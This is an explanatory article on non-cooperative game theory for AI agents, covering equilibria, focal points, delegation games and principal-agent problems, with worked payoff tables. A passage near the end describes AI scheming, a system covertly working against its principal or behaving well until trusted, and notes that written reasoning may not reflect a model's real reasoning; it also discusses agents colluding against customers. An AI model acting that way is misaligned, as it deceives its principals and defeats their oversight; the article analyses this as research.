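# Non-cooperative game theory and AI agents in coordination problems

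## Coordination problems, equilibrium and delegation

Non-cooperative game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies situations in which several parties each make their own choice and the result depends on all the choices together. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use it to predict what the parties will do. It now also applies to AI agents, which screen job applicants, set prices and trade on behalf of people and companies, and which interact with agents working for others. Often everyone would do better if the choices fitted together. In a coordination problem, each party's best choice depends on matching or fitting the others' choices, and usually several combinations would work.

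### Games and equilibria

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Suppose two companies each use an AI agent to exchange invoices, and each agent must pick one of two file formats without consulting the other. The exchange works only if the formats match. A payoff matrix represents the whole game. The rows are agent 1's options, the columns are agent 2's, and each cell lists agent 1's payoff followed by agent 2's.

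| | Agent 2: format A | Agent 2: format B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: format A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1: format B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here, agent 1's best response is to pick the same option as agent 2, whether that is A or B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. Both agents choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. One choosing A and the other B is not, since either agent would gain by switching.

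There is also a third equilibrium, in which both agents use a mixed strategy, meaning that they choose at random with fixed probabilities (a pure strategy picks one option for certain). If agent 2 tosses a fair coin, A and B each give agent 1 half a point on average, so agent 1 loses nothing by tossing a coin too. When both toss coins, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and on average half the invoices fail to arrive.

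Some games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so whichever sides they choose, the loser would have done better by switching. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. His proof constructs a rule that takes any combination of mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards the options that would have done better. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination unchanged. No player has a better option in that combination, so it is an equilibrium.

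Van Damme (2014), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, sets out two reasons Nash gave for expecting players to play an equilibrium. The first concerns a theory that predicts a single combination of strategies for rational players who know the theory. If that combination is not an equilibrium, at least one player does better by departing from it, so the prediction fails. The second concerns large populations whose members play repeatedly and learn which strategies work best. If the frequencies of the strategies settle down, they settle at an equilibrium. The first argument works only if the theory gives a single answer, and the invoice game has three equilibria. The second allows for several equilibria, but the one a population reaches may depend on where it started, and two agents that meet only once have no history to learn from.

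### What "non-cooperative" means

Van Damme calls the name "non-cooperative game theory" misleading because the theory differs from cooperative game theory in what players may do, not in what they want. Cooperative theory assumes an outside mechanism that enforces any deal. Non-cooperative theory makes no such assumption, so a binding agreement must be part of the model, with signing it as a move and the penalty for breaking it included in the payoffs. Nash proposed treating negotiation the same way, with each step of the bargaining as a move in a larger game. In a model of AI agents, a contract that a court would enforce is therefore a move with consequences, and friendly messages are cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs.

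Payoffs do not have to be selfish. In the standard usage described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a player's utility is whatever its behaviour consistently tends to bring about, and the player may be a person, a bee, a firm or a country. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that the consequences players evaluate can include feeling guilt. But applied work often assumes that players care only about their own material gain, and it is disputed whether equilibrium analysis depends on that assumption.

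### Five games

The invoice game is a pure coordination game. The players' interests coincide exactly and the two good equilibria are equally good, so the only difficulty is agreeing on one. A single message would solve this, because once one agent announces a format, the other has no reason to choose a different one.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives a version in which two parties can be friendly or aggressive.

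| Stag hunt | Player 2: friendly | Player 2: aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: friendly | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1: aggressive | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to be friendly, and also for both to be aggressive. Both prefer the friendly equilibrium, but neither can leave the aggressive one alone, because a player who is friendly alone gets nothing. The problem here is avoiding or escaping the bad equilibrium. Myerson thinks players can do this through leadership or by jointly affirming their friendship.

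In the battle of the sexes, named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments, both players want to match and disagree about where. These are van Damme's payoffs:

| Battle of the sexes | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

The players must again agree on an equilibrium, but now they prefer different ones. In the mixed equilibrium, each plays the action for its own favourite with probability 5/6. They then match only 28 per cent of the time and average 5/6 of a point each, which is less than either would get by giving in. They do far better if both can see a coin toss and play Up and Left on heads and Down and Right on tails. Each then averages 3 points, and neither gains by ignoring the coin.

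In crowding games, by contrast, an option becomes less attractive, or at least no more attractive, as more players choose it. In Myerson's example, two people arrive at something that only one of them can use.

| Rival claimants | Player 2: claims | Player 2: defers |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: claims | −1, −1 | 9, 0 |
| Player 1: defers | 0, 9 | 0, 0 |

In each pure equilibrium one party claims and the other defers, but the payoff matrix doesn't determine which party does which. If the players have no way to tell their roles apart, the remaining equilibrium is for each to claim with probability 9/10. Both then claim in 81 per cent of encounters, and the losses from these clashes cancel the gains from the prize of 9, leaving an average payoff of zero. Similarity makes it harder to agree on roles, since two players who always choose alike can never reach either of the good outcomes. Myerson's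 solution is ownership, where the recognised owner claims, the other party defers, and a handshake can transfer the role of owner.

The prisoner's dilemma looks much like the stag hunt, and a few changed numbers make it a different problem.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Player 2: friendly | Player 2: aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: friendly | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1: aggressive | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

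Aggression now gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does: 5 against 3 if the other is friendly, and 2 against 0 if not. The only equilibrium is mutual aggression, although moving from (2, 2) to (3, 3) would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Games in which each player gains by defecting, although all would be better off if all cooperated, are called social dilemmas. This one is not strictly a coordination problem, because neither player's best choice depends on the other's. The players' difficulty is escaping the equilibrium, not finding it or agreeing on it. Promises of friendship will not help, because a player who believes the promise still gains by being aggressive.

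A mechanism, meaning an added rule or institution that changes which outcomes are equilibria, might help the players reach a better outcome. Suppose they first decide whether to sign a contract that fines any aggressor 3 points and takes effect only if both sign. Under the contract, aggression towards a friendly partner brings 2 points instead of 5, and aggression towards an aggressive one brings −1 instead of 2. Friendliness is then the best response to either choice, even though the players' preferences haven't changed. Each player gets 3 if both sign and 2 if either refuses.

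Finding an equilibrium can be the hard part in larger games, though it isn't in any of these five. Even in his worked example, a three-player poker game with one-card hands and only two ranks of card, Nash had to rule out most of the possible bluffs by argument and then solve simultaneous equations.

### Which equilibrium?

Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium will be played when there are several. In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built a general theory of it around two criteria that conflict in the stag hunt. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is better for every player than any other equilibrium. In the matrix above, it is the one where both players are friendly. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either action. Against such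 an opponent, friendliness averages 2.5 and aggression 3, so the equilibrium where both are aggressive is risk-dominant. Being friendly is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other will be friendly with a probability above two thirds. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995.

An argument that van Damme developed with Hans Carlsson suggests why players might choose the safer equilibrium. In a stag hunt, suppose the safe action pays X for certain, while the risky one pays 4 if both players take it and 0 otherwise. Each player sees only a slightly inaccurate estimate of X. If X is above 4, the safe action is best whatever the other player does, and if X is below 0, the risky one is. A natural strategy is therefore to take the risk whenever the estimate falls below some cutoff. A player whose estimate is exactly at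 the cutoff considers the other equally likely to be on either side of it. The risky action is then worth 2 on average, so the cutoff has to be 2. It stays at 2 as the inaccuracy shrinks towards zero, so when X is 3 both players take the safe 3 even though they could each get 4. The proof needs further assumptions, but it shows that slight uncertainty about the payoffs can be enough to rule out the better equilibrium.

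Neither criterion separates format A from format B. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed the focal point for such cases, an option that stands out to all the players and that each expects the others to notice too. In *Bargaining, Communication, and Limited War*, Schelling (1980) reports trying the idea on what he called an unscientific sample of acquaintances and others. When asked to name the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. When told to meet a stranger in New York with no place arranged, an absolute majority picked Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon as the time.

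Focal points helped players coordinate even when their interests diverged. In one version, matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. Of the 22 A players, 16 chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 B players, although matching on tails would have paid them more. If everyone had held out for the $3, nobody would have won anything. Which option stands out depends on who is choosing, however. Schelling's respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut, which may be why they thought of a railway station.

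*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) tested whether the same options stand out to AI agents, using multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The study covered more than 20 models. When asked to coordinate, the models in the main comparison, all open-weight, did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning did not help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then chose the first option on the list, which does not help players coordinate when the experimenters have shuffled the list. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised the models' performance to human level or beyond.

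Results differ for copies of the same model. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open prompts, such as naming a city. When rewarded for matching, copies of the same model agreed 72 per cent of the time and people 31 per cent. When rewarded for differing, as in a crowding game, copies still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people.

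### Principals, agents and the ways they fail

An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In a delegation game, the agents make the choices and their principals receive the consequences. Principals can lose out because an agent pursues the wrong goal, or because faithful agents reach a bad outcome together. Making each agent loyal addresses only the first problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that agents aligned with their principals can still come into conflict when the principals' interests diverge. Researchers have begun to measure both kinds of loss formally.

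The report classifies failures by whether the agents share an objective and whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite having the same objective. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, by now an old model. They trained one on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. Either convention works if everyone follows it. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations without the specialised training and in 31 with it. Hammond and colleagues expect such problems to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. That seems right when agents can talk, but the shuffled lists are a reason to doubt it when they can't.

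The report defines conflict broadly, as any outcome that leaves a Pareto improvement unused when the agents' objectives differ but are not wholly opposed. Examples include wars, lawsuits, and an AI assistant reserving a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The definition also covers mismatches in the battle of the sexes, clashes between rival claimants, and mutual aggression in the prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt is a borderline case between conflict and miscoordination, because both players rank the same outcome first but their payoffs differ in some others.

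Collusion is cooperation that ought not to happen, usually because it harms somebody else. The prisoner's dilemma can also describe two rival sellers, with a high price as the "friendly" action and a price cut as the "aggressive" one. Mutual friendliness is then a cartel, and the equilibrium that looked like a failure is ordinary competition. The payoffs are the same as before, and they leave out the customers' losses because customers are not players in the game.

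## Two self-driving cars choosing routes for their passengers

Two self-driving cars must each choose between route A, the autobahn, and route B, a beachfront road, for a passenger. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) use this example in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* to separate the harm done by a disloyal or incompetent agent from the harm done by agents that work badly together. A car receives a payoff of 6 for taking A and 2 for taking B, based on the speed and comfort of the journey. If both cars take the same route, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B.

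| Cars' payoffs | Car 2: A | Car 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1: A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1: B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If car 2 takes A, car 1 gets 3 from A and 2 from B. If car 2 takes B, car 1 gets 6 from A and 0 from B. Route A is therefore car 1's best response to anything car 2 does, which makes it a dominant strategy. It is also dominant for car 2. In the only equilibrium, both cars take A and average 3, although they would average 4 if they took different routes.

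The game resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that if both cars give way, they meet on the beachfront and get nothing. Only one car should give way, which lowers its payoff from 3 to 2 and raises the other's from 3 to 6. Tossing a coin for the autobahn would give each car 4 on average. Unlike in the battle of the sexes, the result of the toss would have to be enforced, because the losing car still gains by taking the autobahn.

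### What the passengers want

The passengers' payoffs depend on the same two choices, but passenger 1 prefers the beachfront.

| Passengers' payoffs | Car 2: A | Car 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1: A | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Car 1: B | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

Both passengers do best when car 1 takes B and car 2 takes A, which gives them an average of 5. In the cars' equilibrium, the passengers get 2 and 3, an average of 2.5.

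The passengers aren't competing for the autobahn, although the cars' matrix alone makes such competition look like the problem. Route B is never worse than A for passenger 1, and A is never worse than B for passenger 2, so if they drove themselves they would probably reach the outcome they both like best. Passenger 1 on A and passenger 2 on B is also an equilibrium of their game, but a fragile one, since neither would lose anything by switching. The loss occurs because car 1's objective leaves out its passenger's taste for the view.

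Cooperation between the cars would not reliably solve the problem. The cars' average payoff is 4 whichever car gives way, but the passengers' average payoff is 5 if car 1 gives way and only 3 if car 2 does.

### The delegation game and its four measures

A delegation game is a triple D = (S, u, û). S is the set of possible combinations of the agents' strategies, u gives each agent's payoff for every combination, and û gives each principal's payoff.

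Sourbut and colleagues define welfare, w, as the average payoff. Maximal welfare, w\*, is the highest average of any outcome. Ideal welfare, w₊, is the average if every player could have its favourite outcome at once. For the cars, w\* is 4 and w₊ is 6. These differ because the cars can't both have the autobahn to themselves. For the passengers, both figures are 5. The quantity to explain is the principals' welfare regret, ŵ\* − ŵ, which is how far their average payoff falls short of the best available. In the cars' equilibrium, it is 2.5.

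Four measures describe what may cause the regret. Two concern control, meaning how well an agent serves its own principal, and two concern cooperation among the agents. Each pair has an alignment measure, which compares preferences, and a capability measure, which describes how well the agents play.

| Measure | Formula | Cars in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | IA = 1 − ½ × distance between agent and principal | 1/3 for car 1, 5/6 for car 2 |
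| Individual capability | IC = (actual payoff − worst) / (best − worst), given the others' choices | 1 for each |
| Collective alignment | CA = 1 − weighted average distance between each agent and the group | 1/3 |
| Collective capability | CC = (welfare the agents can be relied on to reach − w_ε) / (w\* − w₀) | 0 |

Payoffs must be standardised before distances are measured, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by ten or adding a constant to them doesn't change its preferences. Sourbut and colleagues subtract a central value c from each player's payoffs and divide by a magnitude m. In the route example, c is the midpoint between the player's highest and lowest payoff, and m is the largest absolute value that remains. With the outcomes in the order AA, AB, BA, BB, car 1's standardised payoffs are 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's are −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap is 4/3, so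 car 1's individual alignment, which is 1 minus half that gap, is 1/3. A score of 1 means identical preferences. The scores depend on the choice of distance. Using the mean and ordinary Euclidean distance, as Sourbut and colleagues do in their experiments, would give about 0.24 for car 1 and 0.90 for car 2.

Individual capability is the share of the attainable payoff that an agent secures, given the others' actual choices. Taken literally, this definition penalises cooperation. A car that gives way to a rival on A scores zero, because it gets 2 when it could have had 3. The measure makes sense only as a description of how an agent plays when acting alone, and Sourbut and colleagues estimate it from observations of such play.

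For collective alignment, the group's payoff in each outcome is the sum of the players' centred payoffs, u − c, divided by the sum of the players' magnitudes. Players with larger magnitudes also get more weight in the average distance. The same calculation for the passengers gives 5/8, so the passengers are more aligned with each other than their cars are.

In the formula for collective capability, w₀ is the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium. The term w_ε is the lowest average payoff when each agent may fall short of a best response by its own margin, ε = 1 − IC. A score of 0 means that the agents do no better than the worst equilibrium their individual skill allows. Cars that reliably split up would score 1, whether they do so through messages, commitments, norms or institutions.

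### Perfect control, bad outcome

Suppose every agent wants exactly what its principal wants and always plays a best response. Lemma 2 of the paper shows that this guarantees almost nothing. For any x above zero, however small, there is a game with two such agents, two actions each and a single equilibrium in which the principals' regret is 1 − x of the whole range from worst to ideal welfare. The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma. These payoffs, shared by agents and principals, meet the conditions for x = 0.02:

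| Loyal agents | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 0.99, 0.99 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1: B | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Switching from A to B raises the payoff of an agent's own principal by 0.01 and lowers the other principal's by 0.99, whatever the other agent does. A loyal agent considers only its own principal's payoff, so both choose B and each principal gets 0.01 instead of 0.99. Shrinking x makes the gain from switching smaller and the loss larger, but the equilibrium doesn't change, because a best response depends only on which option has the higher payoff, not on the size of the difference. Greater loyalty or skill wouldn't help, since these agents already score the maximum on both. An agent that gave the other principal's payoff slightly more than 1 per cent of the weight it gave its own principal's would choose A, but it would no longer be perfectly aligned with its principal.

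Similar preferences do not guarantee a good outcome either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a sum, and whoever names less does slightly better. Each therefore wants to undercut the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest sum. Sourbut and colleagues show that as the number of possible sums grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the loss in equilibrium approaches the full range between the best and worst outcomes.

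### Bounds on the loss

Theorem 1 puts an upper limit on the principals' regret:

ŵ\* − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\* × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R

The first term is the loss from misalignment between agents and principals. In it, n is the number of principals, m̂ᵢ is the magnitude of principal i's payoffs, and K is a constant that depends on the choice of distance. The square brackets contain the loss from agents' individual mistakes and the loss from their failure to cooperate. Small mistakes can cause large losses. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium is ideal for everyone, but in which agents that accept slightly less than a best response can get stuck near the worst outcome.

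The factor r\* and the remainder R account for differences in how much an agent's point is worth to its principal. Both cars' payoffs have magnitude 3, while the passengers' have magnitudes 1 and 3, so a point for car 1 is worth a third of a point to its passenger and a point for car 2 is worth a full point. Agents that maximise their own total may therefore make trades that lower the principals' total. This is why perfect individual alignment and perfect capabilities of both kinds guarantee the principals only a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which no principal can do better without another doing worse. R is zero if the ratio of agent to principal magnitude is the same for each pair or if the agents' preferences are identical.

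In the route example, K is 1 and r\* can be set at 2/3. Misalignment then contributes 2.33 to the regret bound, lack of cooperation 0.67 and the uneven exchange rates another 0.67, for a total of 3.67. The actual regret is 2.5, so the bound holds, but it is uninformative here because even the passengers' worst outcome, with both cars on the beachfront, is only 3.5 below their best. A separate result for collective alignment gives a tighter bound. The gap between ideal and maximal welfare, w₊ − w\*, is at most (K Σ mᵢ / n)(1 − CA), which for the cars equals the true gap of 2.

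Partial cooperation can help the passengers a lot or hardly at all, depending on which car gives way more often. Sourbut and colleagues use individual capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and a collective capability of 0.5, which guarantees the cars an average of at least 3.5. When the average is exactly 3.5, the passengers' average regret is between 0.44 and 1.25 if car 1 gives way more often, and about 2.2 if car 2 does.

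Sourbut and colleagues tested their results on random delegation games with about ten outcomes, holding three measures at 0.9 and varying the fourth, with 25 games at each step. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to small games being easy to coordinate in. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, though the bounds became looser. Because the bounds are mathematically proved, the experiments couldn't refute them and only show how large the losses typically are when payoffs are random. No AI system played these games. Sourbut and colleagues also found alignment much easier than capability to estimate from limited observations, because an observer rarely sees what the agents could have achieved but didn't.

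### Cars that learn their routes

In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) simulated self-driving cars learning by trial and error which of two routes to take among human drivers. Across three learning algorithms, cars rewarded only for their own speed averaged 62 to 66 seconds per trip, and the humans averaged 64 to 70. When the reward also counted the delay a car caused everyone else, the cars averaged 58 to 59 seconds and the humans 51 to 52. The researchers had chosen a network in which the selfish equilibrium is also the best outcome for traffic as a whole. The selfish cars had longer trips because they had difficulty learning to reach that equilibrium, and the broader reward made learning easier.

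On real road networks the two usually differ. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt, with learning cars replacing 40 per cent of the human drivers. Selfish cars shortened their own trips by 3.7 per cent and lengthened the remaining humans' trips by 1.7 per cent. When the cars gave the delay to others a weight of 0.1, the humans' loss fell to 1.1 per cent. The cars' own gain rose by 0.05 percentage points, so the safest reading is that considering others didn't slow them down. Doubling the weight cut the humans' loss by only another 0.1 points, while the cars lost 1.3 points and traffic as a whole lost 0.5. The simulated humans didn't adjust to the new traffic, though real drivers presumably would.

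In the two-car game, concern for others doesn't fully solve the coordination problem. A car that gives the other's payoff more than a third as much weight as its own will take B if the other takes A, but it will still take A if the other takes B. With two such cars, the game has two equilibria, and the cars still have to settle which of them takes B.

### Assumptions of the model

Sourbut and colleagues assume one agent per principal. In *ALIGN* (2026), one principal instead collects answers from several language-model agents and ranks them. More agents give the principal more chances of a good answer, as long as their interests don't conflict with the principal's. It isn't obvious how to measure individual alignment for such a team, because the agent whose answer ranks highest may be misaligned even if the average member is aligned.

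The model also assumes full delegation. If passenger 1 could take the wheel, the route problem would disappear, because the beachfront is the right choice whatever car 2 does. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyses the earlier question of when it is rational to delegate to an agent whose alignment and capability are both uncertain. Taking back control would not help in the Lemma 2 game, however, because the principals would face the same temptation as their agents.

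Payoffs in the model are known, but a real agent usually has to rely on what its principal says. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) proves that honesty towards one's own agent is optimal exactly when an honest description already leads the agent to do the best thing that any description could get it to do. This is close to a restatement of the definitions, but it has a practical consequence. If a car gives scenery half the weight it should, its passenger has a reason to exaggerate how much they like sea views.

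Dube tested the idea on 25 language models from five providers. Each model bid for a client in a simulated auction where the winner pays its own bid, and Dube then cut any portion of a bid above 40 by 60%. With every model, clients gained by overstating what the item was worth to them. Seventeen models bid identically, and their clients did best by reporting 1.76 times the true value on average. The experiment shows that a restriction on an agent can make its client's stated preferences a poor guide to their real ones, so a measure of alignment based on stated preferences would also be wrong. It doesn't show that commercial models contain such restrictions, because Dube imposed this one.

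Finally, the model leaves out principals who choose an agent for its effect on the other side, which matters most in games like the battle of the sexes. The Ingolstadt simulations suggest that even buyers without this strategic aim might choose cars that are worse for the group. In one version, only the tenth of self-driving cars with the most influence on traffic took other people's delay into account. Their trips became 0.2 per cent longer than before automation, while the selfish cars' trips became 4.2 per cent shorter. When the tenth was chosen at random, their trips became 3.5 per cent shorter and the selfish cars' trips 3.8 per cent shorter, so a buyer would still have saved slightly more time with a selfish car.

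### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists call it a "principal-agent problem" when a principal delegates to an agent who knows more and may want something else. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that this description fits systems in which a supervisor, either a person or another AI, divides a task among AI agents. The supervisor may face hidden information, which means it doesn't know what kind of agent it is delegating to, as when a passenger buys car 1 without knowing how it values the two routes. It may also face hidden action, which means it can't see what the agent does afterwards. Passenger 1 can normally see which road the car is on, but not if the passenger falls asleep and the car takes the autobahn. The resulting gap between the intended outcome and the actual one is called agency loss.

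Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why AI agents are hard to observe. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a supervising model can't take in everything the models under it have processed. Nobody can reliably interpret a model's internal calculations, and the reasoning it writes out may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. Checking everything could also take longer than doing the task, which would defeat the purpose of delegating it.

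Hidden information can do harm without bad intent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bought and sold belongings for the company's staff, closing 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel run, Anthropic secretly gave some people a smaller model, and they got worse results than those with the stronger one. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that there were 69 participants and that those with weaker agents didn't notice. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, they couldn't observe their agent's individual capability.

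The standard remedy for hidden action is to pay for results. In Rauba and colleagues' example, a mine owner can't see whether a worker makes an effort. A find is worth $2,000 or $500, and effort raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds. A worker whose pay doesn't depend on the find has no reason to try, so the owner expects $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a $2,000 find, effort raises the worker's expected pay by about $33. If that is enough to make the effort worthwhile, the worker tries and the owner expects about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

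Rauba and colleagues apply the same analysis to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. A system that is already secretly working against its principal is a case of hidden action, and one that behaves well until it has gained trust is a case of hidden information. To the objection that AI agents aren't rational in the economist's sense, they reply that developers train them to optimise an objective, so the assumption may fit them better than it fits people. This reply is only partly convincing, because the system may end up with a different goal from the objective used in training. Rauba and colleagues also concede that it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be. Until that is settled, it is hard to say what would serve as the bonus.

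*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that the principal and the AI agent each lack information the other has, and that the agent may change after the principal delegates to it, so a test at the start is not enough. It proposes an explicit mandate that records the agent's purpose, scope, authority and duration, and whether the agent may delegate further.

These remedies address principals' control over their agents, which is already perfect in the Lemma 2 game. There, a bonus tied to one principal's results would reward that principal's agent for taking the extra 0.01. To change the outcome, the bonus would have to depend on both principals' results, and neither principal gains by offering such a bonus alone.

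## The stag hunt: agents that need everyone to take a risk

An agent in a stag hunt, unlike a loyal agent in the Lemma 2 game, gains by cooperating if it expects the others to cooperate. But an agent that cooperates alone does worse than one that plays safe.

Suppose the purchasing agents of four companies can each join a bulk order that goes ahead only if all four join. If it goes ahead, each company saves 10. If it doesn't, the companies whose agents joined save nothing. A company whose agent buys separately saves 3 whatever the others do. Researchers usually give AI agents the traditional version of this game, in which joining is "hunting stag" and buying separately is "hunting hare".

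### How confident an agent must be

If the chance that all three others hunt stag is s, hunting stag brings 10s on average and hunting hare brings 3, so stag is the better choice when s is above 0.3. If the other three decide independently and each hunts stag with probability p, then s = p³, and p has to be above about 0.67.

Larger groups and better safe options raise the bar, and a rule that doesn't require everyone lowers it. These are three versions that experimenters have given to language models:

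| Players | Stag hunters needed | Payoffs: success, hare, failure | Chance of success needed | Confidence needed in each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | all 4 | 10, 3, 0 | 30% | 67% |
| 10 | all 10 | 20, 12, 0 | 60% | 94% |
| 5 | any 3 | 4, 2, 0 | 50% | 39% |

As in the two-player version, everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both Nash equilibria, because no agent gains by changing its choice alone. The four-player game also has a mixed equilibrium in which each agent hunts stag with probability 0.67. All four then hunt stag together in only 20 per cent of rounds, and each agent's average payoff is 3, the same as it would get for certain by hunting hare.

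Risk dominance favours hare. If the three other agents each choose by coin toss, they all hunt stag one time in eight, so stag yields 1.25 on average and hare yields 3. Carlsson and van Damme's argument also favours hare. It uses a model, which economists call a global game, in which players see slightly inaccurate estimates of the safe payoff. *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations* (2025) explains that the cutoff strategies in these games survive the repeated deletion of strategies that are worse than an alternative whatever the other players do.

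In the four-player hunt, an agent whose estimate of the safe payoff is above 10 hunts hare whatever the others do. An agent whose estimate is just below 10 thinks its estimate is equally likely to be the highest, second, third or lowest of the four, so the chance that the other three are all lower is about a quarter. Stag is therefore worth at most 2.5 to this agent, and it hunts hare too. The same step rules out stag for successively lower estimates, down to 2.5. Agents with estimates below 0 always hunt stag, and the same reasoning extends that choice up to 2.5.

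Since hare's actual payoff is 3, the prediction is that all four players hunt hare. With the same payoffs, the cutoff would be 5 for two players and 3.33 for three, so adding the fourth player changes the prediction from stag to hare. In the ten-player game the cutoff is 2, far below the safe payoff of 12. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) points out that a unique prediction makes behaviour easier to evaluate. However, the experiments below gave every agent the exact payoffs, so here the cutoff is better read as a measure of how risky stag is than as a strict prediction.

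### "What should we do?"

People often coordinate on the better equilibrium, but equilibrium analysis struggles to explain why, even when there is hardly any risk. In a handbook chapter on team reasoning, Gold illustrates this with a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low", and both get a higher payoff from matching on high than from matching on low. Choosing high seems obviously right, but standard theory only requires each player to choose the best reply to the other's choice, so a player who expects the other to choose low should choose low too.

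Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed the theory of team reasoning to deal with such cases. A player who identifies with the group asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of choices that is best for the group, and does their part in it. The answer is high in Hi-Lo and stag in the stag hunt. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that standard game theory cannot explain why players choose the outcome that is best for all of them. Gold and Sugden also discuss the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who reasons this way has to give up a best response, whereas in the stag hunt everyone choosing stag is already an equilibrium.

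The standard reply is that beliefs about other people can explain the same choices. In cognitive hierarchy theory, for example, players at the bottom level choose at random, players at the next level choose the best reply to random choices, and players at higher levels reply to those below them. High is the best reply to a random partner in Hi-Lo, so everyone above the bottom level chooses it without thinking as a team.

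The four-player stag hunt can distinguish team reasoning from a hierarchy of reasoning that starts with random players. Hare is the best reply to three random players, so the hierarchy leads to hare, while team reasoning leads to stag. But a group that hunts stag hasn't necessarily reasoned as a team, because each member may expect the others to find stag the obvious choice.

Team reasoning doesn't remove the need for confidence in others either. Suppose each of the four players is a team reasoner with some probability, and the rest hunt hare. Having the team reasoners hunt stag gives the group more than having everyone hunt hare only if that probability is above 67 per cent, the same figure as before. The players now need confidence that the others think as a team, rather than confidence about what they will choose.

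### Learning agents with human-like loss aversion

Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated a two-player stag hunt using programs to represent both AI systems and people. The "AI" programs learned by trial and error which action paid more. The "human" programs followed prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice under risk in which a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Some "human" programs also learned by trial and error, while others knew the payoffs from the start.

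Without memory of earlier rounds, pairs of loss-averse learners hunted stag more often than pairs of ordinary learners, although loss aversion might be expected to favour hare. Ordinary pairs settled on hare. Loss-averse pairs and mixed pairs settled on stag under two of the three definitions of a loss. Under the third, loss-averse pairs chose each action about half the time and mixed pairs settled on hare. When the learners could remember the last two rounds, ordinary pairs hunted stag about half the time.

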